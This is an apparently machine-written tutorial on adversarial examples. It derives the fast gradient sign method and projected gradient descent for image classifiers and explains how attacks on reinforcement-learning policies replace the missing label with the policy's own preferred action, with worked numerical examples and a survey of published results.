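# Adversarial examples made by raising the training loss: from image classifiers to policies that act over time

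## Classifiers, policies and what the attacker may change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a set limit, so that a trained neural network gives a wrong or harmful output. Researchers first studied such inputs in image classifiers, where a change too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one. Similar changes work against policies, which are functions (here, neural networks) that choose actions step by step in a game, a simulator or a robot. Huang, Papernot and colleagues demonstrated this early on with Atari video games in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017). They used a method designed for classifiers, so this section explains classifiers first.

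### A classifier, its loss and two gradients

A classifier takes an input $x$, say the pixel values of a photograph, and returns one score for each of $K$ classes. The softmax function turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Training needs a number for how bad an output is, and the usual one is the cross-entropy loss. If $y$ is the correct label and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the loss is

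$$J(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y$$

In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the photograph shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a fox. The label can also be a distribution that puts weight $y_k$ on class $k$. The loss is then $-\sum_k y_k \log p_k$, which equals the earlier loss when one class has all the weight.

People care about whether the top class is correct, and cross-entropy is a good stand-in for that. If the loss is below $\log 2$, the correct class has more than half of the probability, so the classifier is right. If the loss is above $\log K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, the correct class has less than $1/K$ of the probability, so some other class must be on top. Between those two values, the classifier may be right or wrong.

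The gradient of the loss $J$ lists how fast the loss changes as each of a set of numbers changes. In training, those numbers are the weights $\theta$. The training algorithm averages the gradient over a small batch of examples and moves the weights a small step against it, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta J$, where $\eta$ is the step size. An attacker leaves the weights alone and takes the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x J$, which gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel grew brighter. Backpropagation computes both gradients. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the input gradient to build the fast gradient sign method, which the next section derives.

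### Policies, returns and Q-values

A policy works in a loop with its environment. At each time step $t$, the agent receives a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. The environment then returns a reward $r_t$, which is a single number, and a new state $s_{t+1}$. The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a rule $p(s' \mid s, a)$ for the probability of each next state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

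The policy, written $\pi$, maps each state either to one action or to a probability distribution over actions, $\pi(a \mid s)$. The return from time $t$ is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return for an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action value, or Q-value, $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the expected return for an agent that starts in $s$, takes action $a$ once, whether or not $\pi$ would select it, and follows $\pi$ from then on.

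Suppose a delivery robot is at a junction and $\gamma = 0.9$. If it turns left, it drops its parcel in a bin, earns 1, and the episode ends. If it turns right, it earns nothing but reaches the customer's door, where it can ring the bell for a reward of 10 or turn back for nothing. Either choice ends the episode. If it goes straight on, it reaches the same door one step later, also earning nothing on the way. If the policy always rings, the Q-values at the junction are 1 for left, $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ for right and $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$ for straight on. A Q-value depends on what the agent does afterwards, so if the policy rang only half the time, the Q-value of turning right would fall to 4.5.

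Algorithms for training policies differ in what the finished network puts out, and this decides what an attacker can push on.

The deep Q-network (DQN) in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) has one output unit per available action, and each unit estimates that action's Q-value. The games in the paper had between 4 and 18 actions. The policy takes the action with the highest estimate, so the network outputs no action probabilities.

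*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced the asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). For a game, its network has a softmax output that gives a probability for each action, and a second output that estimates the value of the state. A2C is a synchronous version of the same algorithm.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, and *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced its simpler successor, PPO. Both methods limit how far the policy moves in one update. On Atari games, the policies they train output a probability for each action. In simulated locomotion, an action is a list of real numbers, such as the torque at each joint. The network outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution, from which the agent draws its action. The spread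 of this distribution often does not depend on the input. In *Trust-PCL* (2017), for instance, it is a learned parameter that stays the same at every time step. An attacker who changes the input of such a policy can move only the mean.

*Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains an actor network that maps each state to a single action and a critic network that estimates Q-values. When actions are continuous, a DQN would have to search for the best action at every step, and the actor avoids that search. Dividing the actions into a few settings is of limited help, because three settings per joint already give a seven-joint arm 2,187 possible actions.

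### The observation attack

The attacker in most of this literature changes what the policy receives and leaves the world as it is. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, set this out formally. Each time step runs as follows:

1. The environment is in its true state $s_t$.
2. The attacker picks a perturbed state $\hat{s}_t$ from an allowed set $B(s_t)$.
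3. The policy chooses its action from what it receives, $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s}_t)$.
4. The environment works out the reward and the next state from the true $s_t$ and the action $a_t$.

The set $B(s)$ usually contains values close to $s$, such as every reading within a sensor's margin of error. Without such a limit, the attacker could replace the observation with anything, and the problem would be trivial. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software tool for testing policies, gives the example of a spaceship coming in to land. A false reading puts the ship higher than it really is, so the agent fires its thrusters late and the ship crashes. The attacker changes only the altitude reading, and the agent's own action causes the crash.

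How much harm this can do depends on how much the policy relies on its observations. Zhang and colleagues built a toy environment with three states in which the attacker can make one state look like another. Under attack, the policy that is optimal without an attacker earns no reward because it takes the wrong action in every state, while a policy that picks actions at random earns the same reward as before.

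The $s$ in $\pi(a \mid s)$ is loosely called the state, but for an Atari agent it is a stack of screen images. The agent never receives the emulator's internal state. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues stacked the last four frames so that the network could detect movement. The attacker edits these frames.

Other attackers alter the agent's actions before they reach the environment, the rewards or data from which it learns, the network's parameters, or the environment itself. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys all of these. Environment attacks are the easiest to confuse with observation attacks, because both can show the agent something odd. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025), the attacker makes a fixed change to the environment that could have arisen anyway, and the agent observes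 it correctly. An opponent can also be an attacker. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites work on zero-sum games in which a player with an adversarial policy easily beats a well-trained one. That player changes the true state of the game through its own moves, which an observation attacker cannot do.

### How large a change, and how much knowledge

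To say that a perturbation is small, one needs a way to measure it. Let $\delta = \hat{s} - s$ be the perturbation, with $d$ entries. Three norms are common:

- $\ell_\infty$: the largest single change, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.
- $\ell_2$: the ordinary Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
- $\ell_1$: the sum of all the changes, $\sum_i |\delta_i|$.

The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, caps the chosen norm, and $B(s)$ is then every input within that distance of $s$.

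The choice of norm changes what an attack looks like, so a reported budget means little without its norm. Huang and colleagues fed their policies four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, so the input dimension $d$ is 28,224. They matched the $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ limits by setting each one to the norm of a perturbation that changes every pixel by exactly $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the $\ell_\infty$ limit lets every pixel change by 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image and too small to see. The $\ell_2$ limit becomes $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, or 0.168. The $\ell_1$ limit becomes $\epsilon d$, or about 28, which is enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white if the rest stay unchanged.

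Lillicrap and colleagues point out that robots' inputs often mix positions with velocities, which have different units and ranges. A single $\epsilon$ is therefore a sensible limit only once the inputs are on a common scale.

The set-up also specifies what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the target network's architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute $\nabla_x J$ directly. A black-box attacker does not have the parameters. Huang and colleagues tested two kinds of black-box attacker. One knew the training environment, the training algorithm and its settings, and the network's architecture, but not the random starting weights. The other did not know the algorithm or its settings either. Both could train their own policy on the same game, compute perturbations for it, and hope that these would also work on the target. Both therefore had more access than an outsider with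 no simulator. Wu and colleagues also list an intermediate "gray-box" class for attackers with partial knowledge.

### What a classifier attack takes for granted

An attack that raises a classifier's training loss requires a correct label, a differentiable loss that tracks error, and inputs that can be judged one at a time. These requirements are so ordinary in image classification that papers seldom discuss them, but any of them may be missing for a policy.

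An attacker needs the correct label $y$ to raise $J(\theta, x, y)$, and an image dataset supplies it. A policy's observations do not come labelled with the optimal actions, as Gross and colleagues point out. For example, nobody has recorded the best joystick movement for every screen that a Pong agent might meet. Rewards cannot replace these labels, because they score what happened without identifying what should have been done, and in Atari games the feedback on an action may come thousands of steps later. Huang and colleagues instead treated the action that the policy ranked highest as the correct one, a substitution that needs its own section. Policies trained by imitation are a partial exception, because their training data pair each observation with what a demonstrator did, but the observations that a robot meets in use have no such record.

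**A differentiable loss that tracks error.** The attacker of a policy wants to lower the return, which depends on the environment, and a game emulator provides no derivatives. The attacker can instead use a loss over the policy's outputs, but this does not always exist in usable form. A DQN picks the action with the highest Q-value, so a tiny change to the input almost never changes its choice, and the gradient of a loss on that choice is zero nearly everywhere. DDPG has no action probabilities from which to compute a cross-entropy. Even a smooth loss may not track how much the return falls. Suppose a perturbation cuts the delivery robot's probability of turning right from 0.9 to 0.1. The cross-entropy on "right" rises from 0.11 to 2.30 regardless of which actions gain the lost probability. But each time the robot goes straight on instead of right, the return falls by 0.9, and each time it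 turns left, the return falls by 8. Cross-entropy ignores this difference, which does not matter for a classifier scored on accuracy because all its errors count equally.

A classifier's error rate is an average over separate images, and an attack on one image does not affect the others. A policy's action at one step, however, helps determine what it faces at the next. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes perturbations as compounding along the trajectory, and Wu and colleagues add that an attack's effect may take several steps to appear. The timing of an attack therefore matters, which is why later work gives the attacker a decision process of its own. Suppose the attacker can force only one wrong action on the delivery robot. Forcing the left turn at the junction leaves the robot with a return of 1, while letting it turn right and then forcing it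 to turn back at the door leaves it with a return of 0.

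## How raising the training loss produces an adversarial image

An attack on an image classifier is an ordinary optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most within the budget:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

The perturbed pixels must also stay between black and white, so attackers clip them to that range. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) calls maximising the loss within these limits the inner maximisation problem, because training a network to resist attacks adds an outer minimisation over the weights. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) notes that finding the best perturbation for a deep network is NP-hard. Practical attacks therefore approximate it, and the approximation that takes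 the least computation treats the loss as linear.

### One step along the sign of the gradient

Take a model that really is linear. It computes a score $w^\top x + b$ and picks one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. A perturbation changes the score by

$$w^\top \delta = \sum_i w_i \delta_i$$

Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the attacker can choose each $\delta_i$ independently between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. To raise the score the most, the attacker adds $\epsilon$ where the weight is positive and subtracts $\epsilon$ where it is negative. This perturbation, $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, raises the score by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. To lower the score, the attacker reverses every sign. In logistic regression the loss depends on the image only through this score, so no other perturbation within the limit raises the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues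 tried this on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a dataset of 28 by 28 pixel digits. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, the attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

A deep network is not linear, but close to $x$ its loss has a linear approximation. Writing $g = \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$ for the input gradient,

$$J(\theta, x + \delta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + g^\top \delta$$

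The attacker cannot affect the first term, and the second has the same form as $w^\top \delta$. The same reasoning then gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

The attack costs one run of backpropagation. The earliest attacks, by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, had used a general-purpose optimiser that was far slower.

Other norms give different steps. An $\ell_2$ limit caps the length of $\delta$, and $g^\top \delta$ is greatest when $\delta$ points along $g$. With an $\ell_1$ limit, each unit of change to pixel $i$ raises $g^\top \delta$ by at most $|g_i|$, so the best step puts all the allowed change into the pixel with the largest $|g_i|$. The last two columns show these steps for a three-pixel image with $g = (6, -3, 2)$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$.

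| Limit | Step | Predicted rise in loss | Example step | Example rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ | $\epsilon \lVert g \rVert_1$ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 1.1 |
| $\ell_2$ | $\epsilon\, g / \lVert g \rVert_2$ | $\epsilon \lVert g \rVert_2$ | (0.086, −0.043, 0.029) | 0.7 |
| $\ell_1$ | $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_j)$ on pixel $j$ only, where $g_j$ is the largest entry in size | $\epsilon \lVert g \rVert_\infty$ | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.6 |

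In a real image with a large $\ell_1$ budget, the chosen pixel soon reaches black or white. The attacker then changes the pixel with the next largest gradient, and so on until the budget runs out.

### How tiny changes add up

It may seem odd that a change too small to see can do so much. Goodfellow and colleagues explained it by the number of pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers trained on the ImageNet photographs, has $224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ input values. Suppose that a linear score has weights of average size 0.01 and that $\epsilon = 0.007$, the budget with which Goodfellow and colleagues made a network called GoogLeNet mistake a panda for a gibbon. Each input value then shifts the score by only about 0.00007. But FGSM makes all the shifts point the same way, so they sum to

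$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times 0.007 \approx 10.5$$

If the signs are random instead, most of the shifts cancel. The typical total is $\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.00007$, or about 0.03, which is 388 times smaller than the aligned total. If a logistic model gave the correct class a probability of 99%, the random change would barely affect that probability, while the aligned change would cut it to about 0.3%.

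Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from this that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, whereas earlier accounts had blamed extreme non-linearity. Popular network components behave linearly over long stretches because this makes training easier. One example is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. If networks are that close to linear, a perturbation designed for a linear model should fool them too. On MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.25$, FGSM caused an error rate of 99.9% in a shallow softmax classifier and 89.4% in a maxout network, a deeper model built from piecewise linear units. The maxout network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

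These results are from 2014, on small networks, and each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the brightness range. People can still read digits altered that much, because MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank. Standard tests on colour images now allow changes of 8/255 or 4/255 of the range. The experiment's lasting finding is that a single gradient step can be enough to make a network misclassify an image.

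### Objections to the linear explanation

FGSM can succeed even if the explanation behind it is wrong. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the argument from dimension considers how the perturbation's effect on the score grows with the number of pixels but ignores the growth of the clean image's score. If the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, that score also grows in proportion to the number of pixels, so the perturbation's effect becomes no larger relative to the score it has to overcome. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. At either size, it took an average change of about 0.16 per pixel to make the classifier misclassify 99% of the digits.

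Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem without adversarial examples. The left half of every image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the noise, so an attacker who follows its gradient turns the black half grey and then white, and a person would agree that the class has changed. Linearity is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples. In their explanation, adversarial examples arise when the boundary between the classes tilts until it lies close to the data, which can happen along directions in which the training images hardly vary.

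A more direct test is to check whether networks are linear between an image and its adversarial version. A ReLU network divides input space into a very large number of regions and is exactly linear within each one. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) devised a way to compute every point where a straight line passes from one region to the next. They found many regions between an image and its FGSM counterpart, whereas the linear explanation, read strictly, implies that both should lie in the same region. In normally trained networks, the FGSM direction crossed more regions per unit of distance than a random direction, with a median ratio of 1.36.

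Crossing many regions makes the linear approximation less accurate when the slope differs between them. Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that the gradient at the clean image differed from the gradients along the way by more than 250% on average. The approximation was therefore poor for these networks, but FGSM had still found misclassified images. An attacker only needs the loss to rise enough to change the answer, so the approximation does not have to predict the size of the rise.

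The linear explanation does hold for networks with random weights, as they are before training. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves this for networks with two layers. When the input is scaled to length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values, the output and its gradient both have a size of about 1. The gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$, so a step of roughly constant length along it is enough to flip the sign of the output. Relative to the input, this step shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the proof to networks with more layers. Training changes the weights, however, so neither proof contradicts what Sotoudeh and Thakur measured in trained networks.

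Researchers still have no agreed explanation for adversarial examples, according to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025). Gorton and Lewis suggest superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons and so has to store them in overlapping directions. An attacker can slightly change many features that each overlap a little with a target feature, and the small effects add up. This is similar to the linear argument, in which small changes to many pixels add up.

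Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 hidden units. More superposition mostly made the networks easier to attack, and training them on adversarial examples reduced superposition. The evidence from ResNet-18, a real image classifier, is weaker because they could not vary superposition there and judged its amount indirectly, from how well a second network could separate the classifier's internal activity into features.

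### Many small steps

If the gradient changes within the allowed set, one long step can miss. The loss may rise for the first third of the way and then fall, or a pixel that should at first grow brighter may need to grow darker once other pixels have changed. Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient as it goes:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\right)\right)$$

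Here $\alpha$ is a step size, usually well below $\epsilon$, and $\Pi$ moves the result to the nearest allowed input. For an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the attacker only has to clip each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value and to the valid brightness range. The method is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, used a version that starts at the clean image and changes each pixel by one brightness level out of 255 per step. With a budget of 16 levels, it takes 20 steps. Mądry and colleagues instead started PGD from random points within the limit. For individual images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, they repeated it from 100,000 such points. The runs ended at maxima that were far apart but had nearly equal losses.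 On this evidence, they conjectured that other attacks that rely only on gradients would not do much better, though they allow that there may be isolated higher maxima that PGD does not find.

How much the extra steps matter depends on the network. FGSM finds the best perturbation if the gradient is constant throughout the allowed set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion studied what happens when this stops being true by training a ResNet-18 on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon = 8/255$. At first, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. Then, around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, which would have made the network look far more robust to anyone testing it with FGSM alone.

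FGSM is the weaker attack, but its images can transfer better to other networks. Kurakin and colleagues took images that fooled one ImageNet network and tried them on a second with the same architecture but different starting weights. With a budget of 16 levels, 56% to 58% of the FGSM images also fooled the second network, compared with 41% to 46% of those from the iterative attack. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that many steps fit the perturbation too closely to one network's parameters. A single step may therefore be the better choice for a black-box attacker.

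### Choosing the wrong answer

The attacks so far are untargeted, which means that any wrong class will do. The gradient of the cross-entropy shows which wrong class they favour. If $z_k$ is the score of class $k$ and $p_k$ its probability, then

$$\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y) = \sum_{k \ne y} p_k \left(\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y\right)$$

The step lowers the score of the correct class relative to the scores of the other classes, weighting each of them by its current probability. For a cat photograph with probabilities of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for fox, dog gets nearly three times the weight of fox. An untargeted attack therefore tends to end in a class that already had a relatively high probability.

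A targeted attack aims for a particular class $t$. The attacker puts $t$ in the place of the label and lowers the loss instead of raising it:

$$\delta = -\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, t)\right)$$

Kurakin and colleagues often targeted the class that the network considered least likely. Taking repeated small steps toward that class made the network misclassify more than 99% of ImageNet images, compared with about 63% to 69% for untargeted FGSM. The attacks differ in both target and number of steps, so this comparison does not show that targeting alone makes an attack stronger.

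### Attacking without the true label

A targeted attack on the least likely class doesn't use the correct label, and an untargeted attack can also avoid it. The attacker runs the network on the clean image, takes the most probable class $\hat{y}$, and raises $J(\theta, x, \hat{y})$. If the network classifies the clean image correctly, $\hat{y} = y$ and the perturbation is the same as the one computed from the correct label. In PGD, the attacker has to compute $\hat{y}$ once, from the clean image, and keep it. Updating $\hat{y}$ at every step would start to push the image back as soon as the attack succeeded, because $\hat{y}$ would then be the wrong class.

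Kurakin and colleagues recommended this substitution after finding that a network could classify attacked images more accurately than clean ones. They had trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet with FGSM examples made from the true labels. It scored 76.6% on clean images and between 86.2% and 88.7% on FGSM images, depending on the budget. Their explanation is that a single step computed from the true label changes the image in a simple, predictable way, and the network had learned to infer the label from the perturbation. This effect, which they call label leaking, disappeared when the attack did not use the true label. A network trained and tested with single steps towards the least likely class scored 77.3% on clean images and between 72.0% and 73.4% on perturbed ones. Iterative attacks did not leak labels either, presumably because their output is more varied.

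The predicted label can therefore be the better choice for testing robustness, even when the true label is available. Kurakin and colleagues also suggest a variant that replaces the single label with the model's probabilities for all classes on the clean image. The attacker raises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and those on the perturbed image. The gradient of this loss is zero at the clean image, where the two distributions are identical, so the attacker must first take a small step in a direction chosen some other way.

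Using the predicted label in place of the true one fails when the clean prediction is already wrong. Suppose the photograph with a probability of 0.67 for cat actually shows a dog. Raising the loss on "cat" pushes the prediction towards "dog", the next most likely class, and may correct the mistake. An attacker who knew the true label would leave this image alone. The standard Inception v3 network classified 78.4% of clean images correctly, so it misclassified about one in five. With an image dataset, a tester can find those images and set them aside. Attacks on policies make the same substitution with the policy's preferred action, but the tester usually has no record of the correct action.

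### How robust classifiers are in 2026

A network may have low error under a gradient attack because it is robust, or because its gradients are useless to the attacker, which is called gradient masking. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) recounts how a group of defences accepted at one 2018 conference turned out, shortly after acceptance, to rely on masking. Testers now mostly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

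*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 186 networks on that leaderboard, the newest of which dates from 2024, with ordinary classifiers. On CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the most robust network is 75.28% accurate under attack. The best CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 reached 46% against their strongest attack. On ImageNet, where the budget is half as large and lets an attacker change each pixel by up to four brightness levels, the best figure is 62.12%. These networks are also less accurate on unperturbed images, scoring 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and 78.8% on ImageNet, while the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% and 91.0%.

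Robustness within a small budget also does not make a network classify images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took four robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two candidate classes. Each classifier matched individual people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to set it against another classifier, which is about chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched an individual's choice at least 85% of the time. The pictures were designed to be a hard test, but 17 other robust networks that were not used to make them also agreed with people less often (67.3% of judgments) than people agreed with one another (81.3%).

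## Replacing the missing label with the policy's own preferred action

Huang and colleagues attacked game-playing policies with FGSM by supplying the missing label themselves. For each frame, they ran the policy on the clean input, took the action with the highest probability, and treated that action as correct. If $a^*$ is this action, the loss is the cross-entropy between the policy's output and a one-hot target, which puts all its weight on $a^*$:

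$$J(\theta, x, a^*) = -\log \pi(a^* \mid x)$$

The action $a^*$ serves as a self-label. The attacker takes one FGSM step that raises $J$, passes the perturbed frame to the policy, and starts again with a new self-label on the next frame.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Kurakin and colleagues recommended the same calculation for image classifiers, where its purpose was to prevent label leaking. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, independently used the same loss against an A3C agent that plays Pong. Gross and colleagues were still using it in 2026, against a policy for Mountain Car, a task in which a car must build up momentum to climb out of a valley.

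Huang and colleagues state the assumption behind the self-label, which is that the policy performs well at its task. Gross and colleagues state it more strongly, assuming that the policy is optimal. The calculation doesn't depend on either assumption, because every policy with action probabilities has a most probable action, and the gradient of $J$ exists however badly the policy performs. The assumption matters for the conclusion that a higher $J$ means a lower return.

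### A small example

A tiny policy for a game like Pong might have two input values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and three actions (up, stay and down). Its logits, the scores that go into the softmax, are $x_1$ for up, $x_2$ for stay and a fixed 0 for down. The observation (2, 1) gives logits of (2, 1, 0) and probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The self-label is up, and the loss is $-\log 0.665 = 0.41$.

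The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to each logit is the action's probability minus its weight in the target:

$$(0.665 - 1,\; 0.245 - 0,\; 0.090 - 0) = (-0.335,\; 0.245,\; 0.090)$$

The third logit does not depend on the observation, so the input gradient is $(-0.335, 0.245)$. FGSM uses only its signs, so with $\epsilon = 0.6$ it subtracts 0.6 from the first input and adds 0.6 to the second.

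| | Clean | After FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | (2, 1) | (1.4, 1.6) |
| Logits | (2, 1, 0) | (1.4, 1.6, 0) |
| Probability of up | 0.665 | 0.405 |
| Probability of stay | 0.245 | 0.495 |
| Probability of down | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| Loss on up | 0.41 | 0.90 |

A policy that takes its most probable action now stays instead of moving up, but one that samples its action from the probabilities, as A3C does, still moves up about 40% of the time.

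The probability of moving down has hardly increased, so if that move would lose the point, the attack has done little to make the policy choose it. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues raised this objection to the loss in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017), and it led them and others to propose different losses.

### Why not the loss that trained the policy?

An attack that raises a classifier's cross-entropy reverses what training did, but most policies were never trained on the self-label loss. A policy that learned by imitation to choose among discrete actions may have been trained on a similar loss, a cross-entropy with the demonstrator's actions as labels. An attacker might instead try to raise the loss the policy was actually trained on.

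A DQN trains on the squared Bellman error, which Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write as

$$\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-) - Q(s, a; \theta)\right)^2$$

Here $a$ is the action the agent took, $r$ and $s'$ are the reward and next state that followed, and $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the weights. The loss measures how far the estimate for $a$ is from a better-informed estimate. An attacker who must alter the frame before the agent acts does not yet have $r$ or $s'$.

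Even when both are available, raising this loss does not necessarily produce a bad action, because a prediction with a large Bellman error can still rank the actions correctly. Suppose that the three logits in the example are Q-values, that the agent moved up, and that the first two terms in the bracket add up to 1.9. The estimate of 2 is slightly too high, so the squared error is 0.01. The quickest way to raise the error is to push the estimate higher. With $\epsilon = 0.6$, FGSM raises the estimate to 2.6 and the error to 0.49, and the agent now prefers up by a wider margin.

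Policy-gradient methods such as A3C use a different loss. For each action the agent took, they lower $-A \log \pi(a \mid s)$, where $A$ estimates the advantage $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which is how much better the action was than the policy's average in that state. Because the advantage is measured against the policy's own average, the size of the loss does not show whether the policy is doing well. If every action in a state became worth 100 points less, the advantages and the loss would stay the same.

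The direction of this gradient is more useful. If $A$ is accurate, raising the loss makes better-than-average actions less likely and worse-than-average ones more likely. But A3C computes $A$ from rewards that arrive after the action, and its network has no output that gives each action's advantage in advance. Wang and colleagues point out that if a policy always takes the same action, that action's exact advantage is zero. The loss is then zero for every perturbation. An attacker who has good estimates of the action values can use them directly instead of the training loss.

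A3C's network does have a value output, but Zhang and colleagues explain why a perturbed frame $\hat{s}$ with a low $V(\hat{s})$ is the wrong target for an attacker. $V(\hat{s})$ estimates the return of an agent that really is in $\hat{s}$, but the agent is still in $s$. A frame that shows a nearly lost game may have a low value and still lead the agent to choose the right move in $s$.

### Why the target has to be one-hot

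The self-label discards information, since it keeps the policy's first choice and drops the other probabilities. The variant that Kurakin and colleagues suggested keeps them by using the full clean distribution as the target, but its gradient is zero at the clean input. Writing $p$ for the clean probabilities and $q$ for the perturbed ones, the attacker would raise $-\sum_k p_k \log q_k$. Its derivative with respect to logit $k$ is $q_k - p_k$. Before the attacker has changed anything, $q = p$, and in the example the derivatives are

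$$(0.665 - 0.665,\; 0.245 - 0.245,\; 0.090 - 0.090) = (0, 0, 0)$$

The same happens for any network and any observation. Cross-entropy with a fixed target $p$ is smallest when $q = p$, so its gradient is zero at the clean frame. FGSM takes the sign of this gradient, which is also zero, and leaves the frame unchanged. PGD also leaves the frame unchanged if it starts from the clean frame, because the gradient is zero at every step.

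Researchers who use such losses have found several ways to move away from the point where the gradient is zero. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which trains robust classifiers, first adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the image. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) uses the second derivatives to find the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and approximates that direction with a few extra passes through the network. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with PPO policies, and one of their remedies is to add random noise to the gradient steps.

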